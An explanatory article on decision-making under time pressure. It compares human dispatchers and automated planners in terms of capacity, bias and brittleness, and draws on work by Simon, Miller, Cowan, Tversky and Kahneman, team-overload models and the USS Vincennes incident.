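# Human and automated decision-making under time pressure: bias, capacity and brittleness

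## What makes a decision hard when time is short?

A decision is made under time pressure when a better choice made later can be worth less than a poorer one made now. The extreme case is a hard deadline, where delay does no harm until a set time, after which any choice is worthless. Ambulance controllers, ships' captains and military staffs all make decisions under time pressure. An option is one complete way of acting that someone could choose, which military planners call a course of action.

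People no longer make all urgent decisions alone. An automated planner is software that chooses actions to reach a goal, either by searching a model of the situation or by using a method learned from data. Planners can compare options much faster than people can, but people sometimes notice that the situation differs from the one the plan assumes. The size of each advantage is an empirical question.

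Suppose a dispatcher in an emergency control room has eight free crews and must send one to each of eight incidents. Any of the eight crews can go to the first incident, any of the remaining seven to the second, and so on, which makes 8! = 40,320 ways to assign all eight crews. If the dispatcher needs five seconds to judge each one, checking them all takes 56 hours. With a ninth crew and a ninth incident, it takes three weeks of continuous work.

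A computer that checks a million assignments a second can check every way of assigning eight crews to eight incidents in 0.04 seconds. But with twenty crews and twenty incidents it would need about 77,000 years, so practical planners use search methods that skip nearly all of the possible assignments.

### Capacity, bias and brittleness

The dispatcher's first difficulty is capacity, the number of items, relations or options a decision-maker can process in the time available. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, so a human dispatcher will compare only a handful of the 40,320 assignments.

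Bias is a different problem, in which errors lean the same way across many judgements. A dispatcher who always underestimates driving times across the river will send crews over it too often, on quiet nights as well as busy ones. Noise is variation among judgements that should be the same, as when two dispatchers with identical screens send different crews, or one dispatcher decides differently at the start and end of a shift.

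Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ slightly from those a system was built or trained for. Suppose the planning software has an accurate map and always finds the best assignment, until the police close a bridge. If nobody updates the map, the software will keep routing crews over the bridge, and its plans may look normal even though they are now dangerous.

The three questions are separate because a decision-maker can do well on any one and badly on the others. A dispatcher with time to check every assignment would still rank them wrongly if the driving times were wrong. Correcting the driving times would not help anyone check more assignments. The planner with the outdated map has ample capacity and, on ordinary days, no bias.

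The remedies differ as well. More time or computing power relieves a shortage of capacity. A supervisor who knows the direction of a bias can correct for it, and averaging several independent judgements reduces noise. None of these remedies helps when the map shows a bridge that has since closed. In that case, someone or something has to detect that the model no longer fits.

A trial in which software outperforms dispatchers on a hundred ordinary shifts is good evidence about capacity, and perhaps about bias. It is almost no evidence about brittleness in unusual events, such as a bridge closure, unless the trial included such events.

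### What waiting costs

In the late 1980s, computer scientists formalized the trade-off between decision quality and delay. Boddy and Dean (1989), in *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, called a planning problem time-dependent if the time spent planning affects how well the system performs. Their example was a robot courier delivering parcels in Manhattan. The robot can spend time choosing the order of its stops or working out a path between them, but its parcels remain undelivered while it plans. Finding a route that avoids the Lincoln Tunnel at rush hour is probably worth the planning time, but more planning may gain very little if the next address is straight down Fifth Avenue.

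Boddy and Dean measured how much time planning saved a robot in a simulated grid with obstacles on a fifth of its points. A robot that went around obstacles as it met them took about three times as long as the distance alone required, while one with a complete planned path took 1.07 times as long. A partly finished path saved some of that time, because the planner was an anytime algorithm, a procedure that can be stopped at any moment with a usable answer and tends to give a better one the longer it runs.

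The net value of a decision is then its quality minus the cost of the time it took. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, write this as the difference of two functions, one for the worth of the solution alone and one for the cost of time. A simple version is enough for the dispatcher. Let quality run from 0 to 1, and let it grow with thinking time t as

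Q(t) = q(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

Here q is the quality that the decision-maker would reach with unlimited time, and τ (tau) measures how slowly the decision-maker approaches it. Quality reaches 63 per cent of q after τ minutes and 95 per cent after 3τ minutes. If each minute of delay reduces the decision's value by c, the net value of deciding after t minutes is Q(t) − ct.

An extra minute of thought is worth having as long as it adds more quality than it costs. The rate of gain at time t is (q/τ)e^(−t/τ), which shrinks as thinking goes on. Setting it equal to c and solving for t gives the best moment to stop:

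t* = τ ln(q/(cτ)).

If cτ is as large as q, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and no deliberation pays for itself.

The following figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off between ceiling and speed. A person has a higher ceiling (q = 0.95) than a machine (q = 0.80) but is slower (τ = 5 minutes, compared with 0.1 minute for the machine).

| Cost of delay per minute | Who decides | Best stopping time | Quality at that time | Net value |
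|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Person | 6.7 minutes | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | Machine | 30 seconds | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | Person | 26 minutes | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | Machine | 54 seconds | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the penalty for delay is high, the machine does far better than the person. The person could find a better assignment than the machine given enough time, but has to stop well before then and ends up with one that is both worse and later. When the penalty is low, the person does better. The two do equally well at a penalty of roughly 0.007 per minute. Even with every ability held fixed, whether people or machines decide better depends on the penalty for delay.

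The three problems correspond roughly to terms in the formula. Limited capacity mainly means a large τ. Bias lowers q, so extra time does not correct it. Brittleness is a sudden fall in q when conditions change. Suppose the closed bridge cuts the machine's ceiling from 0.80 to 0.30 but does not change the person's figures. With the high penalty for delay, the machine's net value drops to about 0.27, below the person's 0.37, so the person is the better choice even when time is short. This result depends on the large assumption that the closure would not affect the person's performance.

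The model also oversimplifies. The penalty for delay need not grow at a constant rate; Svegliato and colleagues used one that grows exponentially. And planning doesn't always delay action. When path planning would save little, the best schedule that Boddy and Dean derived had the robot plan only the last leg of its tour, while it travelled the earlier legs. Similarly, a dispatcher can send the three obvious crews immediately and then think about the other five.

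A more serious problem is that the formula needs q, τ and c in advance, and a decision-maker seldom knows them. Svegliato and colleagues tested ways of estimating the stopping point while a program was running. In trials where the program searched for short tours of 50 to 90 cities, a rule that considered only the next step, and stopped once that step was expected to bring no net gain, lost between 14 and 37 per cent of the attainable value on average. A rule that projected the program's progress all the way to the end lost less than 2 per cent. Real progress often comes in jumps with flat stretches between them, and the one-step rule tends to stop on a flat stretch. On two scheduling problems the gap between the two rules was only about 5 per cent, so the loss from looking only one step ahead varies considerably with the task.

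### Bounded rationality

Decades before this work on anytime algorithms, the American social scientist Herbert Simon (1955) argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that no real decision-maker could do what the standard theory of choice required. The chooser must know what outcomes each option could lead to, attach a value to every outcome, rank all the values consistently and, in the usual version, know the probabilities too. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these calculations in situations of any complexity. He proposed replacing this ideal with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms have, an idea now called bounded rationality.

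Simon's model separates the options that exist from the smaller set that the decision-maker considers. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level, a standard that counts as good enough, and sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory rather than scoring each one on a fine scale. They then examine options one at a time and take the first that meets the standard. Simon called this satisficing in a companion paper of 1956. Satisficing is a heuristic, a rule for searching or choosing that ignores some of the information.

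The saving can be large. Suppose the dispatcher will accept any assignment that gets a properly equipped crew to every incident within twelve minutes, and one assignment in a hundred does so. Checking in random order, the dispatcher will find one after about a hundred tries, which takes a little over eight minutes. Checking the full list would take 56 hours. Simon made a similar estimate for chess. From the middle of a game, sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100. That figure is imprecise because it comes from his own rough experiment on two positions. The number of legal continuations matters more, because it makes a full search impractical even for a computer. At a billion continuations a second, the search would take some 30 million years.

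Settling for a "good enough" option can be reasonable when options arrive one at a time, even though a better one might come later. Simon gave the example of a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The man would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 if he had both offers at once, but he may have to accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next. His best acceptance price on any day equals what he can expect to get by holding out and pricing optimally from then on. To calculate it, he needs the probabilities of all future offers, which he does not have. According to Simon, a real seller starts with a high acceptance price, watches what offers come in and adjusts.

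That adjustment keeps the method from getting stuck. The standard rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A persistent chooser may instead look for more options. The dispatcher who finds no assignment within twelve minutes can settle for fifteen, or call the next district and borrow a crew not on the screen. Simon reported, as crude evidence, that when he gave students and friends a problem with an incalculable chance of ruin, they resisted the options he gave them and tried to invent safer ones. A program that searches a fixed list cannot add options unless its designers have provided for it.

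The 1956 paper examined how simple an organism's decision-making can be. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, a much later article, describes the 1956 paper's central model, a toy organism whose only goal is to eat. It explores until it finds food, and it rests once its energy passes the level it needs. It doesn't compare probabilities or maximise anything. Whether this rule keeps the organism alive depends on how food is distributed in its environment, so the rule has to be judged together with the environment.

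Later writers disagree about what Simon meant by bounded rationality. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* presents it as the root of "rationality of type II", in which finding the best answer is feasible but takes more time and effort than it is worth. On that reading, the stopping formula above is a simple example of bounded rationality. *Embodied Heuristics* argues that Simon meant neither optimising under constraints nor a catalogue of human irrationality, which is how some psychologists use the term.

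Simon's article mostly supports the second view. He argued mainly that the organism generally does not know the costs of further search, and so cannot weigh them against the benefits. But in the same article he also works out the optimal price for the house, and allows that a chooser may set the aspiration level rationally.

The dispute affects what counts as a mistake. If the stopping formula is the standard, a dispatcher who acts a minute before t* has made an error, however small. On Simon's account, a dispatcher who takes the first adequate assignment without calculating a stopping time may have made no error.

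## How much can a person weigh at once, and what does a deadline change?

Simon's case for satisficing rested on the claim that human capacity is small, but in 1955 he had few measurements of it. Miller (1956) gathered psychologists' measurements in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. His article is the source of the popular belief that people can hold about seven things in mind. Miller suspected that the number was a coincidence, because it turned up in experiments on two different abilities.

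People can reliably sort a single quantity, such as pitch or loudness, into only a limited number of classes. In a typical experiment, listeners heard tones of different pitch and identified each by a number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenter added, listeners could reliably sort them into only about six classes. The figure was about five for loudness, four for saltiness, and between 10 and 15 for the position of a pointer on a line. People can distinguish more things that differ in several ways, although they judge each quality less precisely. When tones varied in six ways, with five values for each, listeners could tell apart about 150 of the 15,625 combinations.

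Miller concluded that memory for a short list, by contrast, is limited by the number of familiar units, which he called chunks, however much information each one contains. People could repeat back about nine binary digits, or about five words drawn from a list of 1,000. A binary digit carries one bit of information, the amount needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities, while each word carries about ten. If memory held a fixed amount of information, people who could recall only nine digits could not have recalled even one word.

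Larger chunks therefore let a person remember more. Miller described a psychologist, Sidney Smith, who practised translating groups of binary digits into single numbers (101 becomes 5, for example) until he could repeat 40 binary digits without error. Volunteers who studied the same codes for five or ten minutes gained much less than expected, apparently because they lost part of the next group while translating the previous one. Someone working against a deadline can rely on chunks learned beforehand, as expert chess players do, but has little time to build new ones.

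### Four items or seven

In an ordinary memory test, people silently repeat and group the items, so the result depends on these techniques as well as on how much they can store. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed experiments that made repetition and grouping difficult, and estimated a smaller capacity of about four items.

In one experiment, people saw an array of small coloured squares for a tenth of a second and, after a short gap, a second array in which one square might have changed colour. They were nearly perfect at spotting a change among one to three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more. In an experiment by Cowan, adults played a rhyming game on a screen and ignored digits coming through headphones. Now and then the game stopped and they had to report the latest digits. They recalled about 3.5 in the right position however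 long the list was, compared with 5.4 when they had been listening to the digits. A control room is often more like the condition in which people ignored the digits, since a report may come over the radio while the dispatcher is dealing with something else.

Cowan put the average adult's limit at three to five chunks, and the range across individuals at two to six. Psychologists still disagree about the number. *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice* argues that the standard calculation misses weaker memories, some of which people can retrieve if a cue directs them to the right item after the display disappears. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared Cowan's four-unit account with a rival seven-unit one. On one of their tasks, a long display and a brief one gave the same average capacity, which counts against the explanation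 that the two accounts differ because some tests show the material for longer.

For the dispatcher, it makes little difference who is right. Eight crews exceed either limit before anyone has thought about the incidents.

### Variables that depend on one another

People making a decision have to hold facts in mind and also consider them together, because how much one fact matters often depends on another. Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, measured how many interacting variables people could interpret. They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students experienced with this kind of data, so unfamiliarity was unlikely to explain a poor result.

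Participants saw bar graphs of invented data and completed a written description to match. A two-variable problem might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A third variable, such as icing, could change the size of that difference, and a fourth could change the effect of the icing. So that harder problems did not simply involve more reading, the researchers compared each one with a pair of simpler problems that had the same total number of bars.

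Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three variables and four. With five, participants did no better than chance. Graeme Halford reported in a University of Queensland news release about the study, *How much information is too much information?* (2005), that people working on four-variable problems made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". He warned that an overloaded worker may be unable to continue or, more seriously, may simplify the task by leaving something out and so make the wrong decision. He considered the problem particularly serious under time pressure or where unusual combinations of circumstances are likely.

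The result does not mean that people can manage only systems with four variables. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* points out that difficulty depends on how much a person must process at once, and that someone controlling a complex system usually adjusts one input after another. A dispatcher can likewise deal with one incident at a time.

Splitting the problem this way works only if the parts are nearly independent. Suppose crew A is four minutes from an injured cyclist and five minutes from a heart patient, while crew B is six minutes from the cyclist and twenty from the heart patient. A dispatcher who starts with the cyclist will send crew A, because it is nearer, and the heart patient will wait twenty minutes for crew B. If the dispatcher considers both incidents together, crew B will go to the cyclist and crew A to the heart patient, and neither patient will wait more than six minutes.

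Combining several variables into one also reduces mental load, but it hides how they are related. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which depends on distance and time. A dial shows speed as a single value, which is enough for a driver who only wants to know the current speed, but it doesn't show how the speed would change if the same distance took longer. Similarly, a single suitability score for each crew saves the dispatcher effort, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from driving time, which the dispatcher needs to know when a road closes.

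### How long a choice takes

In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick timed people as they pressed the key that matched whichever light came on. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lights, a pattern now called Hick's law:

T = b log₂(n + 1).

Here n is the number of equally likely signals and b is a constant that depends on the person and the task. The time is b for one signal, 2b for three and 3b for seven, so each rough doubling of the number of signals adds the same delay.

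The law describes people who already know which response goes with which signal. Practice reduces the time each extra option adds, and extra options add almost no time when the right response is obvious, such as pressing down the finger that has just felt a buzz. When a person has to examine the merits of each option, the time rises in proportion to the number of options, which is faster than the law predicts. A dispatcher who spends five seconds on each crew needs 40 seconds for eight crews and 80 for sixteen.

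Hick's law also leaves out the possibility of answering sooner and making more mistakes. Psychologists often describe that trade-off with the drift-diffusion model, which applies to quick choices between two options. In the model, a person keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at zero. The total moves towards the correct answer at an average rate v, the drift, while random fluctuations of size s push it up and down. The person chooses the correct option if the total reaches +a first, and the wrong one if it reaches −a first. The fluctuations can lead the same person to make different choices on the same evidence, which is one source of noise.

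The accuracy formula follows from the strength of the evidence at the moment of choice. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, a total of a makes the favoured one more likely by odds of e^(2va/s²) to 1. The probability of a correct choice is therefore

P = 1/(1 + e^(−2va/s²)).

The average total at the moment of choice is a times the chance of being right minus a times the chance of being wrong, which simplifies to a tanh(va/s²). The total moves at an average rate of v, so dividing by v gives the mean decision time:

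T = (a/v) tanh(va/s²).

With v and s both set to 1, changing only the threshold gives these results, in arbitrary units of time:

| Threshold a | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

Halving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 cuts decision time to less than a third and lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. Doubling it from 1 to 2 makes decisions take two and a half times as long and raises accuracy by 10 points. Longer deliberation has diminishing returns, as in the dispatcher's stopping formula.

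In the model, a person can also waste time on a hard choice. If the evidence is so weak that v is only 0.1, a person with the threshold at 1 takes 1.00 units of time instead of 0.76 and is right only 55 per cent of the time. If the evidence is weak because the options are almost equally good, the person would do better to pick one and move on. A person who faces a mixture of easy and hard choices can do this by lowering the threshold as time passes.

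### What people leave out

The drift-diffusion model assumes that evidence keeps arriving until the person decides. In many decisions, however, the person has to choose which evidence to look at, and a deadline may come before they have seen it all. Payne, Bettman and Johnson compared ways of making decisions under these conditions in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), a technical report that preceded their 1988 journal article.

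Suppose the dispatcher must pick one of eight crews for a patient in cardiac arrest, and compares them on driving time, equipment, experience and hours already worked. In weighted adding, the thorough method, the dispatcher scores a crew on each attribute, multiplies each score by the attribute's importance and adds up the results before moving to the next crew. Elimination by aspects is a heuristic that starts with the most important attribute. The dispatcher rejects every crew that is too far away, then every remaining crew without the right equipment, and continues until one is left.

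Payne and colleagues programmed a computer to apply ten such rules to random problems with two, five or eight options, each described by two, five or eight attributes. They measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two numbers, and simulated a deadline by stopping each rule after 50, 100 or 150 steps. An accuracy of 1 meant choosing as well as complete weighted adding, and 0 meant choosing no better than at random.

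Without a deadline, some shortcuts did almost as well as the full calculation, though none did well on every set of problems. When a few attributes mattered much more than the rest, picking the option that was best on the most important one had an accuracy of about 0.90 with about 40 per cent of the effort. In one set of problems where the attributes mattered about equally, adding the scores without weighting them had an accuracy of 0.89 with about half the effort.

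With only 50 steps, elimination by aspects became the most accurate rule in three of the four types of problem. The accuracy of weighted adding fell from 1 to about 0.2 in one type, while that of elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. After 50 steps, a dispatcher using weighted adding may have scored three crews in full and learned nothing about the other five, one of which may be the nearest to the patient. A dispatcher using elimination by aspects would already have checked how far away every crew was.

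Payne and colleagues assumed that every step took the same time, which they acknowledged was an oversimplification. The simulation also supplied the correct importance of each attribute. A dispatcher who wrongly ranked equipment above driving time could eliminate the best crew at the first step.

To see whether people made similar adjustments, the researchers had volunteers choose between gambles on a computer that recorded what information they looked at and for how long. With 25 seconds for each choice, people mostly worked faster and became a little more selective. With 15 seconds, they also concentrated on the more important information and changed their method, comparing the gambles on one attribute at a time instead of studying each gamble in turn. People would be expected to read less when they have less time, so the change of method is better evidence of adaptation. They could have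 used their 15 seconds to study one or two gambles thoroughly instead.

People adapt less reliably when there is no fixed deadline but delay reduces the reward, as in the stopping formula. *When time is money* reports experiments on this situation. In a simulation, a rule based on the most important attribute again performed best. Participants generally adjusted to the penalty for delay, but those told to emphasise accuracy earned less, on average, than those told to emphasise saving effort, because they lost more through delay than they gained from extra care. Telling staff to be careful can therefore make their decisions worse when delay reduces the benefit.

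### How a team becomes overloaded

Sharing work among more people increases capacity, but they have to coordinate, and one person's mistakes become work for others. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (Hubbard, Kott and Martin, 2016) presents a mathematical model of a headquarters that sends commands to people in the field. In the model, headquarters makes more mistakes as its workload rises, and every mistaken command creates new problems for it to handle.

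Their two equations combine into one. If the workload is L and u new orders arrive from above, the workload after the next exchange with the field is

L′ = u + K L f(L), where f(L) = 1/(1 + e^(−(L − m)/w)).

The fraction of commands that are wrong, f(L), follows an S-shaped curve that reaches one half when the workload L equals m. A smaller w makes the curve steeper. Each wrong command creates K requests for further decisions, so K is low when people in the field can correct a bad order themselves.

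As an invented example, suppose m = 20, w = 2 and K = 2. With 12 new orders at a time, the workload settles at about 12.6, and only 2 or 3 per cent of commands are wrong. With 13, it never settles. It rises from 13 to 16 over the first eight exchanges, which might look like an ordinary busy shift. Four exchanges later it is 62, and nearly every command is wrong. A manager who had seen the team handle 12 orders comfortably would have little reason to expect 13 to overwhelm it.

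When K is below 1, the workload cannot run away like this, although the error rate can still rise steeply. Hubbard and colleagues therefore recommend giving people in the field more authority to correct mistakes, shedding excess work and reducing the need for coordination. They also simulated a larger hierarchy, where an overloaded unit passed requests up to its superiors, who then overloaded their other subordinates. Adding a coordinator who moved work away from overloaded units raised the workload at which the organisation collapsed, but the collapse was still sudden.

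The model shows how a team could fail but does not estimate how often real teams do. Its authors take the S-shaped curve from laboratory tasks and write that there is little conclusive evidence of a trade-off between speed and accuracy in team decisions. Evidence is also limited for recent advice on combining people with software. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* recommends prepared routines and shifting tasks between team members as conditions change. Both suggestions fit the evidence on chunks and overload, but they come from a literature analysis and expert workshops, not from trials that measured decision quality.

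Between 2004 and 2007, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) observed military teams under a heavy flow of information in a series of simulated battles, described in *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015). The Army was considering lightly armoured units that would depend on drones and ground sensors to find the enemy from a distance, and planners worried that soldiers would not be able to absorb so much data. Soldiers sat in mock vehicles with prototype command systems and fought a well-trained opposing force on a computer-simulated battlefield.

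The researchers recorded where the enemy was, what the sensors had detected, and what the soldiers seemed to have understood, judging by their conversations and actions. With these records, they could distinguish two causes of a poor decision. The team lacks information if the sensors missed an enemy unit, and lacks capacity if the sensors reported the unit but nobody took it in. In the second case, more sensors could make the problem worse. From this programme and a related one, Kott and colleagues conclude that awareness of the situation strongly affects a mission's outcome, and that working together to form a shared picture is difficult.

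## Which biases distort human decisions under pressure?

People who have taken in all the relevant information can still misjudge it in a predictable direction. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, traced many such errors to a few heuristics that people use to estimate probabilities and quantities. They compared these heuristics to judging distance by how sharply an object appears, which usually works but often leads people to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in clear air.

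### Anchoring

When people estimate a number, they often start from an initial value and adjust it, usually by too little. Tversky and Kahneman called the resulting bias anchoring. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at, and then to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

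The starting value can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave others the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The answer is 40,320, which is the number of ways to assign eight crews to eight incidents. A dispatcher who trusted the higher estimate would think that 100 assignments were about 4 per cent of the possibilities, when they were about 0.25 per cent.

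Anchoring may also explain why people are too optimistic about plans with many steps. If 90 per cent of the marbles in a bag are red, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row, replacing the marble each time, is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, most people preferred betting on those seven draws to betting on a single draw with a 50 per cent chance of winning. They seem to have started from 90 per cent and adjusted too little. A plan that depends on seven independent steps, each 90 per cent likely to succeed, is also slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

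Anchoring has replicated well for factual estimates. In the Many Labs project, dozens of laboratories repeated well-known experiments with more than 6,000 people. They asked some participants whether more than 100 babies are born in the United States each day, and others whether fewer than 50,000 are. The first group's estimates averaged 3,200 and the second group's averaged 26,700. Weber and Röseler (2025) call the effect "very robust".

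Yoon, Fong and Dimoka note in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that anchoring results are less consistent when people state what they want or would pay. A 2025 replication of a field experiment on what residents would pay to manage water runoff found an effect of 3.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3.4 to 10. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists it as a failure in its entry on *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing*. An arbitrary number is therefore more likely to distort a dispatcher's estimate of a driving time than the dispatcher's preference between two plans.

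### Availability and overconfidence

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman called this heuristic availability. They read out lists of well-known men and women, then asked which sex appeared more often. Participants wrongly chose whichever sex had the more famous names.

Availability can also lead planners to underestimate dangers they find hard to imagine. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many different committees could be formed from ten people, the median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 for both, because every choice of two members leaves out a group of eight, but small committees are easier to picture. A dispatcher who handled a flood last month will probably think of flooded roads before a closed bridge.

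Some of the early evidence for availability has not held up well. Tversky and Kahneman reported that people think more words begin with r than have r as their third letter, although the reverse is true. They had chosen r and other consonants that are unusually common in third place. When Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a broader set of letters in 1998, people's estimates did not follow the pattern availability predicted.

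Overconfidence is excessive certainty about one's own judgement. Researchers often measure it by asking people for a range that they are 98 per cent sure contains the true value. The true value should fall outside the range 2 per cent of the time, but Tversky and Kahneman reported that in most studies it did so about 30 per cent of the time. They suggested that people start from their best guess and do not move far enough from it in either direction. In 2013, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey found the same pattern outside the laboratory, where financial executives' 80 per cent ranges for stock market returns contained the actual return only 36 per cent of the time.

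The size of the error depends on how the researcher asks the question. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, one group named values that they thought the true figure had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. It exceeded them 24 per cent of the time. A second group saw those values and estimated the odds that the true figure would exceed them. They gave an average probability of 34 per cent to events that happened 26 per cent of the time, so they were not certain enough.

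### Framing, confirmation bias and plan continuation

Framing is the effect on people's choices of describing the same outcomes in different ways. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options were the same, but 78 per cent of this group chose the second. The proposed explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and take more risks to avoid losses. Many Labs reproduced the effect at about half its original size.

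Confirmation bias is a tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief, or to interpret evidence as if it did. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed a rule such as "add two each time" and tested only sets that fitted it. The actual rule was any three numbers in ascending order, and only six students got it right on their first attempt. Later experiments have produced similar results. However, the success rate rises to about 60 per cent when people have to find two complementary rules, which makes them test more varied sets.

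Expectations can also change what people see in complete data. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people studied invented records of mental patients, each with a diagnosis and a drawing by the patient. The participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes. They still saw the expected link even when the records showed the opposite. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to availability, because suspicion brings eyes to mind.

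Plan continuation means pressing on with a plan after the facts have changed. One possible cause is reluctance to waste what has already gone into the plan. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running a company that had nearly finished developing a radar-evading aircraft when a competitor began selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 chose to spend the last of the budget on finishing it. In a version where the company had not yet spent anything on the project, 10 of 60 chose to spend the same sum. Many Labs found a small effect in a related test, in which people were asked whether they would sit through a football game in freezing weather if they had paid for the ticket.

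In a 2002 flight simulation by Douglas Wiegmann, Juliana Goh and David O'Hare, pilots who met bad weather early in a trip flew on for longer before diverting than those who met it late. They were also more optimistic about the conditions, so they may have pressed on because they had misjudged the weather. Reluctance to waste effort already spent would have had the opposite effect, so it does not explain every case of flying on into bad weather.

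Military planners can also become emotionally attached to their own plans. In *Programming Coup D'Oeil*, a student paper for the US Naval War College, Gaines (2010) argues that staff officers keep defending a course of action after better ones have appeared, and that planning software would not, because it has no such attachment. He reports no trial of staffs or software. A planner can also continue a bad plan because of an outdated map rather than attachment.

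### Does a deadline make the biases worse?

If people start from an anchor and adjust gradually, they should stay closer to it when they have less time. A dispatcher who hears a caller guess "ten minutes" might settle on eighteen minutes with enough time but only thirteen if interrupted. The five-second multiplication experiment does not test this, because no participants were given more time.

In 1983, Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund found that greater time pressure increased anchoring, ethnic stereotyping and the influence of first impressions. More recently, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues built a formal model of gradual adjustment from an anchor and tested it in four studies with 898 participants, but they could not confirm that having less time moved estimates closer to the anchor. Anchoring disappeared in the two studies that departed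 from the classic procedure.

A second mental task also uses up capacity, so it should have a similar effect to a deadline, but Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, found no sign that it changed how much people anchored. These results count more against the adjustment account than against anchoring itself. The anchor may affect judgment immediately, for example by bringing to mind facts that agree with it, in which case extra time would not help much.

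Evidence on framing is also mixed. Lisa Guo, Jennifer Trueblood and Adele Diederich reported in 2017 that time pressure increased framing effects in choices between gambles. But in 2007, Eric Igou and Herbert Bless found that framing effects grew when people thought more about the problem.

Together, these experiments do not support a general rule that deadlines increase bias. Deadlines do affect which information people use, as Payne and colleagues showed with gambles. In a review of earlier research for air-safety investigators, Li adds that people may also divert effort from the decision to coping with the stress. A dispatcher under pressure can therefore leave out important information and make worse decisions without being more biased.

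### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The airliner was on a scheduled flight to Dubai with some 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The missiles hit the airliner about seven minutes after radar first detected it. The captain had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire.

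The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the radar data and the operators' actions. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team compared this record with the crew's testimony.

| | What the system recorded | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A civilian code throughout | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
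| Altitude in the last minute | Climbing through 12,000 feet | Descending, with several recalling 7,000 to 8,000 feet |
| Speed near the time of firing | About 380 knots | 445 knots, in one operator's account |
| Route | Inside the airway, about 3 miles from its centre line | Turning away from the airway into an attack position |

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. Iranian fighters had also flown during a sea battle in April. The airliner was heading towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings.

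The first mistake had a plausible technical cause and probably did not come from expectation. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner on his console, but for almost 90 seconds the equipment kept receiving signals from near the airfield as the airliner flew on. It could have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. Operators then announced an F-14. One officer stood up and told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement.

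The altitude error is harder to explain. The captain received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. After that, the crew member relaying information about air contacts reported that it was descending, although his display would have shown a steady climb. Drawing on advice from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who examined the case, Fogarty described "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious attempt to make the evidence fit an expected situation. Similarly, people in the experiment with the patients' drawings saw a link that the records contradicted.

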